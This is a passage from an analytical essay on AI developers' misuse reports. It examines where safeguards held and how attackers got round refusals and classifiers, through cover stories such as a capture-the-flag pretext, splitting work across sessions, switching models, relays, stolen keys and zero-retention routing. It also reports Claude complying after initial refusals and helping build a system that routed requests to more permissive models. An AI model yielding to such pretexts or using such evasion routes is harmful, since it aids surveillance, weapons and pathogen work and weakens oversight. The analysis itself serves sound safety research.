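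The type of harm explains much of the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports. Anthropic based its strongest claims on hacking, while OpenAI's 2026 reports mostly cover propaganda and scams. Anthropic also reports, much as OpenAI does, that most propaganda fails to find a real audience. Google's May 2026 report says that criminals used AI to find and exploit an unknown software flaw, but that AI gave propagandists no breakthrough. One team reached both conclusions at the same time, so neither the date nor a company's general outlook can explain why they differ.

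But the companies also disagreed about hacking itself in the second half of 2025, in reports only weeks apart. The most likely reason is the type of product. The hackers in OpenAI's October report asked ChatGPT for code and phishing emails, and OpenAI said its models had not run any of the Russian-speaking malware developer's tools. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002, by contrast, had Claude Code carry out attacks. Using an agent doesn't guarantee success, though, since the Malaysian platform was also built with Claude Code and was still rated only a Two.

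The companies' different definitions of uplift add to the gap, since 8,913 fake articles are a gain in scale but not a new ability.

The difference in dates matters more for the 2026 comparison. OpenAI published its last detailed hacking cases eleven months before Anthropic's September report, and Google's view of hacking agents changed considerably in that time. OpenAI might now reach a stronger conclusion about hackers too, but it has not published a comparable set of cases.

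Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so its account of hacking is probably more dramatic than typical misuse. That choice probably also makes its finding about propaganda more convincing, because if even the operations it considered most notable mostly failed to find an audience, the ones it left out are unlikely to have done much better.

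## Where did safeguards hold, and how did attackers respond?

In a number of published cases, a model refused a request or a classifier blocked it, and the developer could see what the attacker did next. The attacker's next move is better evidence about a safeguard than the refusal, because a refusal causes only a short delay if the attacker gets the answer they wanted a minute later.

| Next move | Who met the safeguard | What they ended up with |
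|---|---|---|
| Gave up | A user who wanted a program to knock websites offline (Gemini) | Nothing more from that session |
| Went ahead without the model | A Chinese user planning a campaign against Japan's next prime minister (ChatGPT) | A campaign that hardly anyone saw |
| Rephrased | Hackers linked to China (Gemini) | Advice they could use against a real system |
| Rephrased | A Chinese police academy student (Claude) | Guidance on controlling ten named citizens |
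| Split the work | An Iranian spyware developer (Claude) | Spyware |
| Split the work | A missile group in Yemen (Claude) | Guidance software and an apparently failed test |
| Changed model | A platform for virologists (Claude) | Answers from a rival's model |
| Changed model | The Chinese AI lab Zhipu (Claude Fable) | Answers from an older Claude model and a rival's |

Few attackers in these reports gave up, partly because investigators have little to write about someone who leaves after one refusal. A refusal can also look more important than it was. The refusal in the second row made the headline of Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the campaign still went ahead.

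### A new story for the same request

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the simplest response to a refusal, which is to ask again with a cover story. Hackers linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. When they then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practice hacking as a game, Gemini gave them information they could use against the real system. They apparently learned from this, because they opened many later requests about phishing and attack code with the same story.

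TEMP.Zagros, the Iranian group that pasted its server's address into Gemini, also ran into refusals while developing malware. It responded by posing as a student finishing a university project and as someone writing a paper. Google does not say how much more help the group got through these pretexts, but the group probably lost more by revealing the address than it gained from them.

Google disabled the assets behind both operations. But it noted that the contest questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant, which puts them in what OpenAI calls the gray zone.

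Anthropic found the same weakness in a more serious case. A student at a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control, for example by intercepting their petitions or summoning them for coercive interviews. In a linked case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" here. It does not report what happened to the ten people.

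When Claude objected, some attackers rephrased their requests, which sometimes changed only the wording and not what they got. The Russian speaker behind the radio operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to stories based on anonymous sources, which may have been less dangerous for the people concerned. When Claude pointed out that the operator's system for scoring staff gave weight to politics, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. Claude also identified a document from the company behind the Malaysian election platform as political defamation, and the company negotiated milder wording while it went on building the same thing.

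Claude can also refuse the worst requests and still help an operation continue. One operator, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, wanted to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur military units. Claude refused requests for covert interrogation and large-scale creation of fake personas. But it drafted the recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they came in and advised the operator, who spoke no Arabic, on how to continue.

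### Splitting the work

Attackers can also divide a job into pieces that look harmless, as the Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report did.

In a similar case reported by Anthropic, an Iranian used free Claude accounts to develop spyware aimed at other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer later spread the work over smaller sessions. The finished program could log keystrokes, take screenshots and extract passwords saved in a browser. Anthropic saw the developer build and test the program but did not see it used, so this case is at level two on the success ladder.

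The 90 percent refusal rate is a share of requests, so it doesn't measure how much of the spyware the model helped build. If a program has 20 parts and its developer asks for each one in several ways, a model can refuse most of the requests and still supply all 20 parts. A refusal rate for the split-up requests would be more useful, but Anthropic does not give one.

Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two units linked to Iranian security agencies, but it helped with much of their surveillance software, including tools for profiling. One product was a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks.

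When an attacker splits work across many sessions, each exchange may look like ordinary programming to a classifier that checks them one at a time. To catch this, a developer has to review the sessions together, so it has to have kept them. This is one reason Anthropic keeps all traffic on its newest models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days.

### A rocket test in Yemen

The most alarming case of split-up work comes from northern Yemen, where a group used Claude Code in place of software engineers in three weapons programs. The programs were for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

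Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group concealed what the software was for, and no single session revealed the whole plan. The group later test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

The safeguards may have had nothing to do with the rocket's failure. Rockets fail for many reasons, and Anthropic does not claim that the blocked requests contributed. The case reaches level two because of the software, and arguably level three because of the launch. Anthropic has no evidence that the group had a working weapon in service.

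Before the ban, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude, so the group can continue at least some of its development work.

Anthropic describes three other cases in which people in China or Russia developed weapons software, and mentions no refusals in any of them. A Chinese researcher developed 12 versions of a program for planning attacks on air defenses and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic's safeguards flagged some of the content, which helped link the researcher to Chinese military institutions, but the work continued until the ban. A team of Russian freelancers got as far as loading code for a swarm of attack drones onto real circuit boards.

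Anthropic recently launched new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. Its safeguards presumably covered those areas less thoroughly when these groups were active, so later cases will be a better test of the classifiers.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic has long used classifiers to block a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. In September 2026 it published five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support such weapons. To its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

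The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research on making chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Klein said the company did not know whether anyone intended to make a weapon.

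The classifier blocked every exchange related to the application. But the request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers knew these customers disliked refusals, so they had built a system that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

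The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit documents that described it in more reassuring terms. The classifier had kept Claude from writing the application, but it probably did little to delay the research.

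The safeguards seem to have been more effective in the second case. A researcher in a country without official access to Claude spent several weeks planning experiments on how highly dangerous bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. This knowledge could help scientists recognize a pandemic strain early if one emerges naturally, or help someone create such a strain. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Haiku 4.5. Both belong to the company's weakest class of models, and Anthropic explains that its classifiers block such work on the stronger ones.

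Anthropic estimates that the researcher gained little, and far less than a stronger model would have offered. It calls the help "primarily clerical", but the help included suggesting ideas for studies and helping to design them, which most scientists would not call clerical. Anthropic describes no attempt by the researcher to use a stronger model. The classifiers could plausibly have confined the researcher to the weaker models, but habit or price could have had the same effect.

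The third case involved a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5. A customer of an unauthorized reseller had it draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, disable the immune system. In about an hour, Claude produced the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the dosing and the statistical plans.

No classifier blocked this, because the application was about weakening a virus by removing one of its genes. The safeguard's designers had left this kind of research outside its scope. But as Anthropic notes, knowing what a gene does is just as useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen its effect.

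The last two cases also fell mostly outside the classifier's scope. One researcher built a catalog of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules based on them, with the stated goal of developing painkillers. The other redesigned toxins for a national research program and told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. The classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and these were specialists working on new compounds. Anthropic banned both accounts in May for using Claude from unsupported regions, after the classifier had let the work through and Claude had helped with it.

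Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, because it can't reliably recognize a user's intent. The company wants to reserve its strongest biology capabilities for users it has checked. This is reasonable, because it is easier to verify a user's institution than their intent. But the checks will have to be much stricter than those for ordinary accounts, because the chikungunya platform's operator returned with newly registered identities.

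The five cases are also a small part of what Anthropic found. It searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and identified about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

### Why was there no misuse of Fable or Mythos?

The strongest claim for safeguards in any of these reports is that Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. For other kinds of harm, it says only that none of the cases it chose to publish involved these models, except one distillation case.

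Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. If someone asks Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, or tries to distill it, classifiers send the request to a weaker Opus model. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to approved users.

| Model | When people could use it | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | From April 2026 | Partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend or build critical software |
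| Fable 5 | June 9–12, then from July 1, 2026 | The general public |
| Mythos 5 | June 9–12, then gradually from late June 2026 | Project Glasswing partners, at first only some in the US |

The gap in June was caused by US export controls on both models, not by criminals. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not quickly check users' nationality. Bove (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable was available worldwide again on July 1.

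The public could use Fable for only about nine weeks of the nine months that the September report covers, and many of the cases with known dates are from before its release. The hacktivist was active in the spring and the fake dating profiles in April, and Anthropic knew of four of the five biology cases by May. Fable's safeguards therefore can't explain why these people didn't use it. The short list of approved users is enough to explain why they didn't use Mythos.

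There is direct evidence that safeguards worked in at least one case. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, tried to distill Fable's hacking abilities, but Fable's safeguards degraded the attempt so much that Zhipu gave up on it. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They were right about Opus 4.6, which has no safeguards that block hacking requests, according to Anthropic's Fable announcement.

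Laboratory tests also support Anthropic's claim. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a range of harmful behavior, and found none. An outside partner tried harmful hacking requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable did not comply with any of the requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

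Researchers at Amazon also got past some of the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model it tested could write the same code, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5. The bypass therefore would have given an attacker nothing that weaker models did not already offer. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time.

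This also suggests that many attackers did not need Fable. The Russian spies, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist all used older models to harm their victims. Someone who breaks in with a stolen password may have little use for a model that is better at finding unknown flaws. But GTG-50020 was not satisfied with the older models and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model.

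The remaining possibility is that Anthropic missed some misuse. In April, a small group gained access to Mythos Preview, partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group got in on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. If so, Anthropic's claim about malicious activity still holds, but the company had failed to stop unauthorized people from using its most restricted model.

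Anthropic should find misuse of Fable more easily than misuse of older models because it keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days. But investigations take time, and Anthropic may not have found some attacks from July and August before the report appeared on September 10. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Without those figures, it is hard to judge how surprising it is that none of the reported cases involved Fable.

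It is also unclear how Anthropic counts a blocked request. If a hacker asks Fable for help and an Opus model answers instead, the company could record the case under either model.

Dates and access terms explain most of the absence before July. After that, the effect of Fable's safeguards is hard to separate from the appeal of older models, because the safeguards are part of why a hacker would choose an older model. Zhipu's employees switched for that reason. The safeguards therefore explain some of the later absence, but nine weeks is too short to show how well they will hold up.

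### Where the blocked requests went

Zhipu's switch is an example of displacement, in which an actor moves from a well-guarded model to a weaker, less guarded or rival one. Displacement can make the same safeguard look very effective or almost useless, depending on what one measures.

Suppose 100 criminals ask a company's newest model for help and its safeguards stop all of them. Sixty then get help from one of the company's older models, 30 go to a competitor, and ten give up. The safeguards have stopped 100 percent of the misuse on the newest model, but only 40 percent across the company's models and 10 percent worldwide.

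The ten percent estimate is too low if the other models are worse, because the 90 criminals who found another model may achieve less with it. The safeguard's effect on them is the difference between what they could have done with the newest model and what they can do with the next best one available. That difference was probably large for the bird flu researcher and close to zero for the flaws in Amazon's report.

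The difference can also shrink quickly because the weaker models keep improving. When Fable would not answer a biology request in June, Anthropic sent the request to Opus 4.8. By August, it was sending such requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had also made the classifier less strict, mainly for everyday health questions, but the classifier still redirected virology requests. Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application, and it would probably have done so even if the reseller's customer had asked Fable that month.

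Distillation could narrow the difference further. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba between May and July 2026. It warns that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities from Claude without Claude's safeguards. People who use such a model would not have to get past Anthropic's classifiers.

Using several models is displacement only if a safeguard caused the move, and AI developers rarely see enough to know whether one did. The dating-app studio gave other companies' models separate jobs, but Anthropic does not say that a refusal led to this. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic could tell because the platform's developers used Claude to write the code that sent requests elsewhere.

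Developers can make it harder for attackers to move to another company's model by warning one another. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after being banned, and this tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan propaganda operation on Claude. Anthropic also told other AI companies about the chikungunya platform and the dating apps.

Such warnings don't help once an actor runs a model on its own computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and, as the consultant requested, can write a report on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform uses a locally installed model, so it can still operate.

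## Which attackers and attempts never appear in the reports?

Whatever Mali's intelligence service does with its locally run surveillance platform will stay out of the misuse reports unless someone other than an AI developer discovers it. Other attempts drop out later, because a developer doesn't notice them, doesn't look into them or decides not to publish them. The number of cases that readers see is the product of four quantities:

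published cases = attempts × share detected × share investigated × share published

Suppose 1,000 criminals try to misuse a model in a year, with each criminal's whole campaign counted as one attempt. The developer detects 10 percent of the attempts (100), investigates a fifth of those (20), and publishes a quarter of its investigations, so readers see five cases.

If a developer reports five cases one year and then doubles its detection rate, it will report ten the next year, even though criminals were no more active. If the number of attempts doubles instead, but the developer publishes only half as large a share of its investigations, it will report five again.

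| Year | Attempts | Detected | Investigated | Published | Cases readers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| Second year, with better detection | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 25% | 10 |
| Second year, with more attempts and less publication | 2,000 | 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 5 |

The developers don't give these shares for their case reports, so no one can estimate the number of attempts from the number of cases. Anthropic's first report in its series had four cases, and its September 2026 report has more than 40. Attempts may well have increased between the two reports, but Anthropic also began to cover weapons, biology and distillation.

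*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, has the same problem in its index of AI incidents, which uses Anthropic's ban numbers. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and their criteria can change, so the numbers are not a consistent measure over time.

### Attacks that developers can't see or recognize

A hacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home leaves no record with the company that made it, so evidence of AI use has to come from the attack itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group recognized that the criminals who planned to exploit an unknown software flaw had used AI because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw. The criminals could have deleted both, which would have left Google with much less reason to suspect AI.

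When an attacker uses a stolen AI key, the developer can see the activity but attributes it to the wrong customer. Anthropic says a stolen key gives an attacker this cover, along with free computing power and something to resell. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties built a tool that switched between stolen keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. When ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's AI keys during a break-in, they switched to those keys for their own attacks.

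Anthropic did find these cases, so a stolen key does not always hide misuse. Scans of government networks would stand out on a florist's account but might look like ordinary work on a security company's. An owner who notices an odd bill may also replace the key, which ends the misuse without anyone learning what the thief was doing.

Resellers buy or steal access to a model and sell it, often to people in countries the developer doesn't serve. The developer sees the reseller's accounts but not who makes each request. The application for research on orthopoxviruses, for example, came through a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together, these customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic describes about an hour of one customer's work and does not say what the others were doing.

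Some hackers set up their own relays. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked group, UNC5673, that mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia. UNC5673 used a service that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Another China-linked group tried to use a program that automatically registers premium accounts and then cancels them. Google says such tools can hide individual patterns of use from safety monitoring and protect attackers from the effects of bans.

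Pooling also divides the evidence among developers. If a group sends a third of its requests to each of three developers, none of them sees the whole campaign, and each may see too little to justify an investigation. Google suggests that developers analyze network data to find the relays. Finding a relay can lead to a ban, but it does not by itself reveal who was using the relay or why.

Relays occasionally expose people who thought they were using another company's model. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had been secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance camera data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic would not have seen this request if Kimi had handled it. In the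 reverse case, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to what it called Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model, so any misuse by those customers would be missing from Anthropic's records.

Finally, developers can miss misuse because they have agreed not to keep the data. Under zero data retention, which banks and law firms have good reasons to want, a developer does not store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Automated filters can still check each exchange as it happens, but nobody can review several sessions together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* considers such review necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse.

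The platform that gave virologists access to Claude used a zero-retention service to hide what they were asking. Anthropic learned that the blocked chikungunya application would normally have gone through this platform, so it may have made the discovery only because one request took a different route. After the bans in May, the platform's customers continued to access Claude through Anthropic's zero-retention partners.

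Anthropic has also changed its retention rules. When it introduced the 30-day storage requirement for Fable and Mythos in June 2026, eligible customers could keep zero retention on older models, according to its support pages. All the hacking cases in the September report involved older models. Anthropic has since said eligible customers will also get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until a new system is ready.

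In the new system, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and sends its warnings to the customer without Anthropic's employees having to review them. This could improve detection, since a customer such as a bank knows better than Anthropic what its staff normally do. But if the bank's security team handles a credential theft on its own, the case may never reach Anthropic's investigators or the public. A later fall in published cases could therefore result from the new system rather than from less misuse.

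### Bans without an investigation

A developer can ban an account without finding out what its user was doing. When Anthropic suspects that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can ask for proof of identity and ban the account if none arrives. This stops a lot of abuse with little effort, but it produces no case study. In the records, a scammer banned this way looks the same as a student in Shanghai who wanted homework help.

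The dating-app studio could easily have gone unreported. The vast majority of its accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic notes that it often removes such accounts through its general enforcement against account abuse. If Anthropic had done only that, the studio would have lost its accounts, but nobody would have learned about the 25,000 people talking to its fake profiles.

Investigators' findings also depend on where they look. Anthropic's search for biological research covered activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", so it can't show how much similar work went on elsewhere. Developers also block countries such as China, where even harmless users are breaking the rules. The nationalities in the reports are therefore poor evidence of where misuse comes from. Still, the September report includes misuse from other countries, involving a French advertising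 agency, officials of the United Arab Emirates and a surveillance company that appears to be Israeli-Singaporean.

What gets reported also depends on tips from outsiders. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in that report after such tips. OpenAI told Anthropic about the repeat offenders behind the Kenyan case, and researchers who track the Wagner Group alerted it to the radio operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic might have found both eventually. But the radio operation got the highest Breakout Scale rating of the nine, so if Anthropic had missed it, the published operations would look considerably less successful.

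### Do developers mostly catch the careless?

Many of the people in these reports revealed themselves partly through their own mistakes. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros, for example, pasted its own server's address and encryption key into Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group called such mistakes "critical operational security failures". A more careful group would have removed those details first.

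Three Iranian propaganda operations made a similar mistake. Their staff used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide that they were in Iran, then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their job was. Some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer.

A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau was more discreet some of the time, using Claude to find suppliers, request prices and write tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, including oxygen systems for aircrews. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Without those briefings, the requests might have looked like ordinary purchasing.

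Anthropic writes in its discussion of biology that open malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Sophisticated actors can keep each request plausible. Some users may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Someone in that position today could sincerely describe a project to Claude as vaccine research.

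Reports can greatly understate the share of careful attackers if developers detect them less often. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 attackers are careless and 200 are careful, and that a developer detects 12 percent of the careless attackers and 2 percent of the careful ones. It catches 96 careless attackers and four careful ones. Its investigators could easily conclude that almost all attackers are careless, even though one in five is careful.

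Suppose 400 of the careless attackers read the published reports and learn to be careful. The developer now catches 48 careless attackers and 12 careful ones, or 60 instead of 100. The number of attackers and the detection system haven't changed, but the number caught has fallen by 40 percent, and the share of careful attackers among them has risen from 4 to 20 percent. It would look as though there were fewer but more sophisticated attackers.

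Developers also catch people who are good at hiding. The Russian spies of GTG-20006 probably belong to one of the most experienced hacking groups in the world, and GTG-1002 built an elaborate system to disguise what it was asking Claude to do. But several companies and governments are already watching for well-known groups, as Microsoft was when it found the first five groups in 2024. The reports therefore probably overrepresent careless and well-known attackers, and the attackers most likely to be missing are careful people whom nobody is looking for yet.

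### Why a better safeguard can raise or lower the count

A stronger classifier flags more requests for investigators to follow up, so the number of published cases can rise because a safeguard has improved. The chikungunya investigation, for example, began when Anthropic looked into a blocked application. Without the classifier, the model would have answered, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

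A stronger safeguard can also reduce the number of cases by driving attackers to other models. Zhipu gave up on Fable's hacking abilities after the safeguards spoiled its attempts. Anthropic could report this because Zhipu had tried. If another company hears about it and decides not to try, Anthropic will have no attempt on Fable to detect.

The same improvement can have both effects. Suppose 100 criminals use a model each year, and its developer catches ten of them. A new classifier raises the detection rate to 40 percent, so the developer catches 40 the next year. Criminals hear about this, and the year after, 70 of the 100 who would have used the model choose a competitor's instead. The developer catches 12 of the remaining 30.

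The number of criminals using the model stayed level in the second year and then fell by 70 percent, but someone who saw only the counts of 10, 40 and 12 might think that misuse had surged and then subsided. Comparing only the first year with the third would be just as misleading, because the count rises slightly while misuse of this model falls sharply. This developer's count also can't show where the 70 criminals went, which is a separate question of displacement.

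Weakening a safeguard can also raise or lower the count. If a developer relaxes a classifier that was blocking too many harmless questions, it loses some leads, but more attackers may try the model and reveal themselves in other ways. Interpreting a change in the count requires knowing at least whether the detection system changed and whether attackers left.

### Why developers publish, and what they leave out

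OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. That count includes only the networks OpenAI chose to report, so it doesn't show how many others the company banned. Anthropic says it picked its September 2026 cases because they were notable and novel.

That choice makes sense for a report that warns people about new dangers, but it can hide changes in ordinary misuse. If the number of routine phishing attempts tripled, a report on novel threats might not mention it. A method can also disappear from the reports because it has become common. An attack run by AI agents was remarkable in November 2025 but may not be worth a case study by 2027.

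*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of publicly disclosed AI agent failures, warns that people seldom report safeguards that work and that its counts depend on who publishes. It also gives each malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. OpenAI's count of 40 networks has the same weakness, because a large scam center and a few propaganda accounts each count as one.

Anthropic says it publishes its reports out of a sense of responsibility. It hopes to help other developers recognize similar misuse, inform governments and the public, and strengthen everyone's defenses. OpenAI connects its reports to its mission, which it says requires stopping authoritarian regimes from using AI to coerce critics, monitor communities or secretly interfere in democracies.

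Critics also see a commercial motive. In November 2025, the day after Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report, Jones (2025) wrote in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* that with AI marketing, "the more apocalyptic the better". Customers can take a story about spies using Claude for a hacking campaign as evidence of how capable Claude is. This is a plausible way to sell a product whose buyers want the most powerful model available.

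Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* agrees that the reports are marketing but says they are mainly meant to build trust, by showing that the developer detected an attack, intervened, stopped it and added protections. Forrester, a research and advisory company, still argues that security teams should take the reports seriously, because only the companies that provide the models can see this activity. It adds that traditional security companies rarely publish so much about attacks on themselves. Forrester has an interest here too, since it sells research on AI security and recommends that security chiefs use the reports to argue for bigger budgets.

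The political motives are easiest to see when a case bears on a policy the developer cares about. OpenAI needs data centers, and in June 2026 it reported that a probably Chinese campaign had been blaming them for high electricity prices. OpenAI called the debate legitimate and gave the campaign the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, though readers might still conclude that opposition to data centers is a foreign invention. If OpenAI had only wanted to discredit its critics, it would probably have made the campaign sound more influential.

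Anthropic's biology cases support its argument that developers should check users' identities and store some of their data. In its distillation cases, it accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. Anthropic may be right about both, and its firsthand experience of misuse gives it good reason to propose remedies. But a developer with different policy goals might have picked other cases from the same files.

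Developers also have strong reasons not to publish. By publishing a case, a developer admits that criminals used its product and, usually, that it helped them. Publication can also upset customers whose keys were stolen, interfere with a police investigation or teach other attackers. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions, countries and research techniques, partly to avoid exposing the scientists to harm. A developer that publishes no cases may also look better to a casual reader than one that publishes 40.

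These motives conflict, and their balance probably differs from case to case. A developer gains most from reporting a dramatic attack by a foreign government that ended with a ban, and least from reporting a dull one that its safeguards missed for a year. Anthropic has still published some embarrassing details, including that Claude helped with Chinese surveillance over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Such admissions make the individual accounts more credible, but they don't make the selection representative, because the developer may have picked even an accurately reported case for being unusual.

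### What crime and drug-safety statistics can teach

Criminologists, who have faced this problem for much longer, call crimes that never enter the official record the "dark figure". *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to what AI developers disclose, and treats the missing cases as a basic feature of the record rather than a minor caveat. The paper is mainly about AI systems that misbehave on their own, but its argument also holds for misuse.

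OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of the samples in the runs behind two cases it reported, so part of the gap is known. Knowing the share covered helps in estimating the total number of incidents. If the monitors had checked a random fifth of the samples and found ten incidents, a reasonable estimate for the total would be 50, adjusted for false alarms and missed incidents. The misuse reports don't give a comparable figure.

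Criminologists also survey a random sample of the population, asking people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it to the police. If police reports rise while the share of people who say they were victims stays level, people have probably become more willing to report crimes. A similar survey of companies could show whether break-ins are becoming more common, whether or not AI developers detect them.

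This method works only partly for AI misuse, because burglary victims know they were burgled, but a hacked company usually can't tell whether the hacker used a model. Official complaint figures don't solve this problem either. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) notes that many victims of online crime never complain to the FBI, and that in earlier years the FBI's email fraud figures included scams with cloned voices without listing them separately.

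Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to voluntarily report suspected side effects. Most side effects go unreported, and a news story about a drug can sharply increase the number of reports, so regulators don't use the raw number to calculate how dangerous a drug is. They often compare proportions instead. If liver damage accounts for 4 percent of the reports about one drug but 1 percent of those about other drugs, regulators have a reason to investigate, but they don't yet have proof that the drug is to blame.

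Proportions are easier to interpret than totals because some of the unknown detection rates cancel out. Suppose a developer catches 20 hackers in one year, five of whom use agents. The next year it catches 40, and 20 of them use agents. The total may have doubled just because detection improved. But if detection improved by the same factor for both kinds of hacker, the rise from 25 to 50 percent reflects a real shift toward agents.

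That condition is hard to meet. Agents make many more requests than people do, so they may be easier to detect, and a new detection tool might improve the odds of detection for one group more than the other. The method also doesn't work for case studies that a company chose for their novelty, because agent attacks were more likely to be chosen while they were new.

A list of everyone a developer caught for a certain kind of misuse would be more useful than a set of case reports. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for hacking, which found rising risk scores, comes closer to such a list than any of the case reports. But it includes only accounts that Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found, so careful and well-hidden attackers are still missing.

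## Does the study of 832 banned accounts show a trend?

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk and compared the two halves of the year. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half to 56.1 percent in the second. This rise is the best candidate for a real trend because the study compares hundreds of attackers over time by a single standard, which none of the case reports does.

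The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned for hacking that year. The researchers chose the ones whose activity they knew in enough detail, and they don't say how many they left out. The study probably includes few accounts that were banned early, because those leave little activity to study. Early bans, like those of the two new North Korean accounts in 2025, are among the safeguards' clearest successes.

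### From accounts to 13,873 observations

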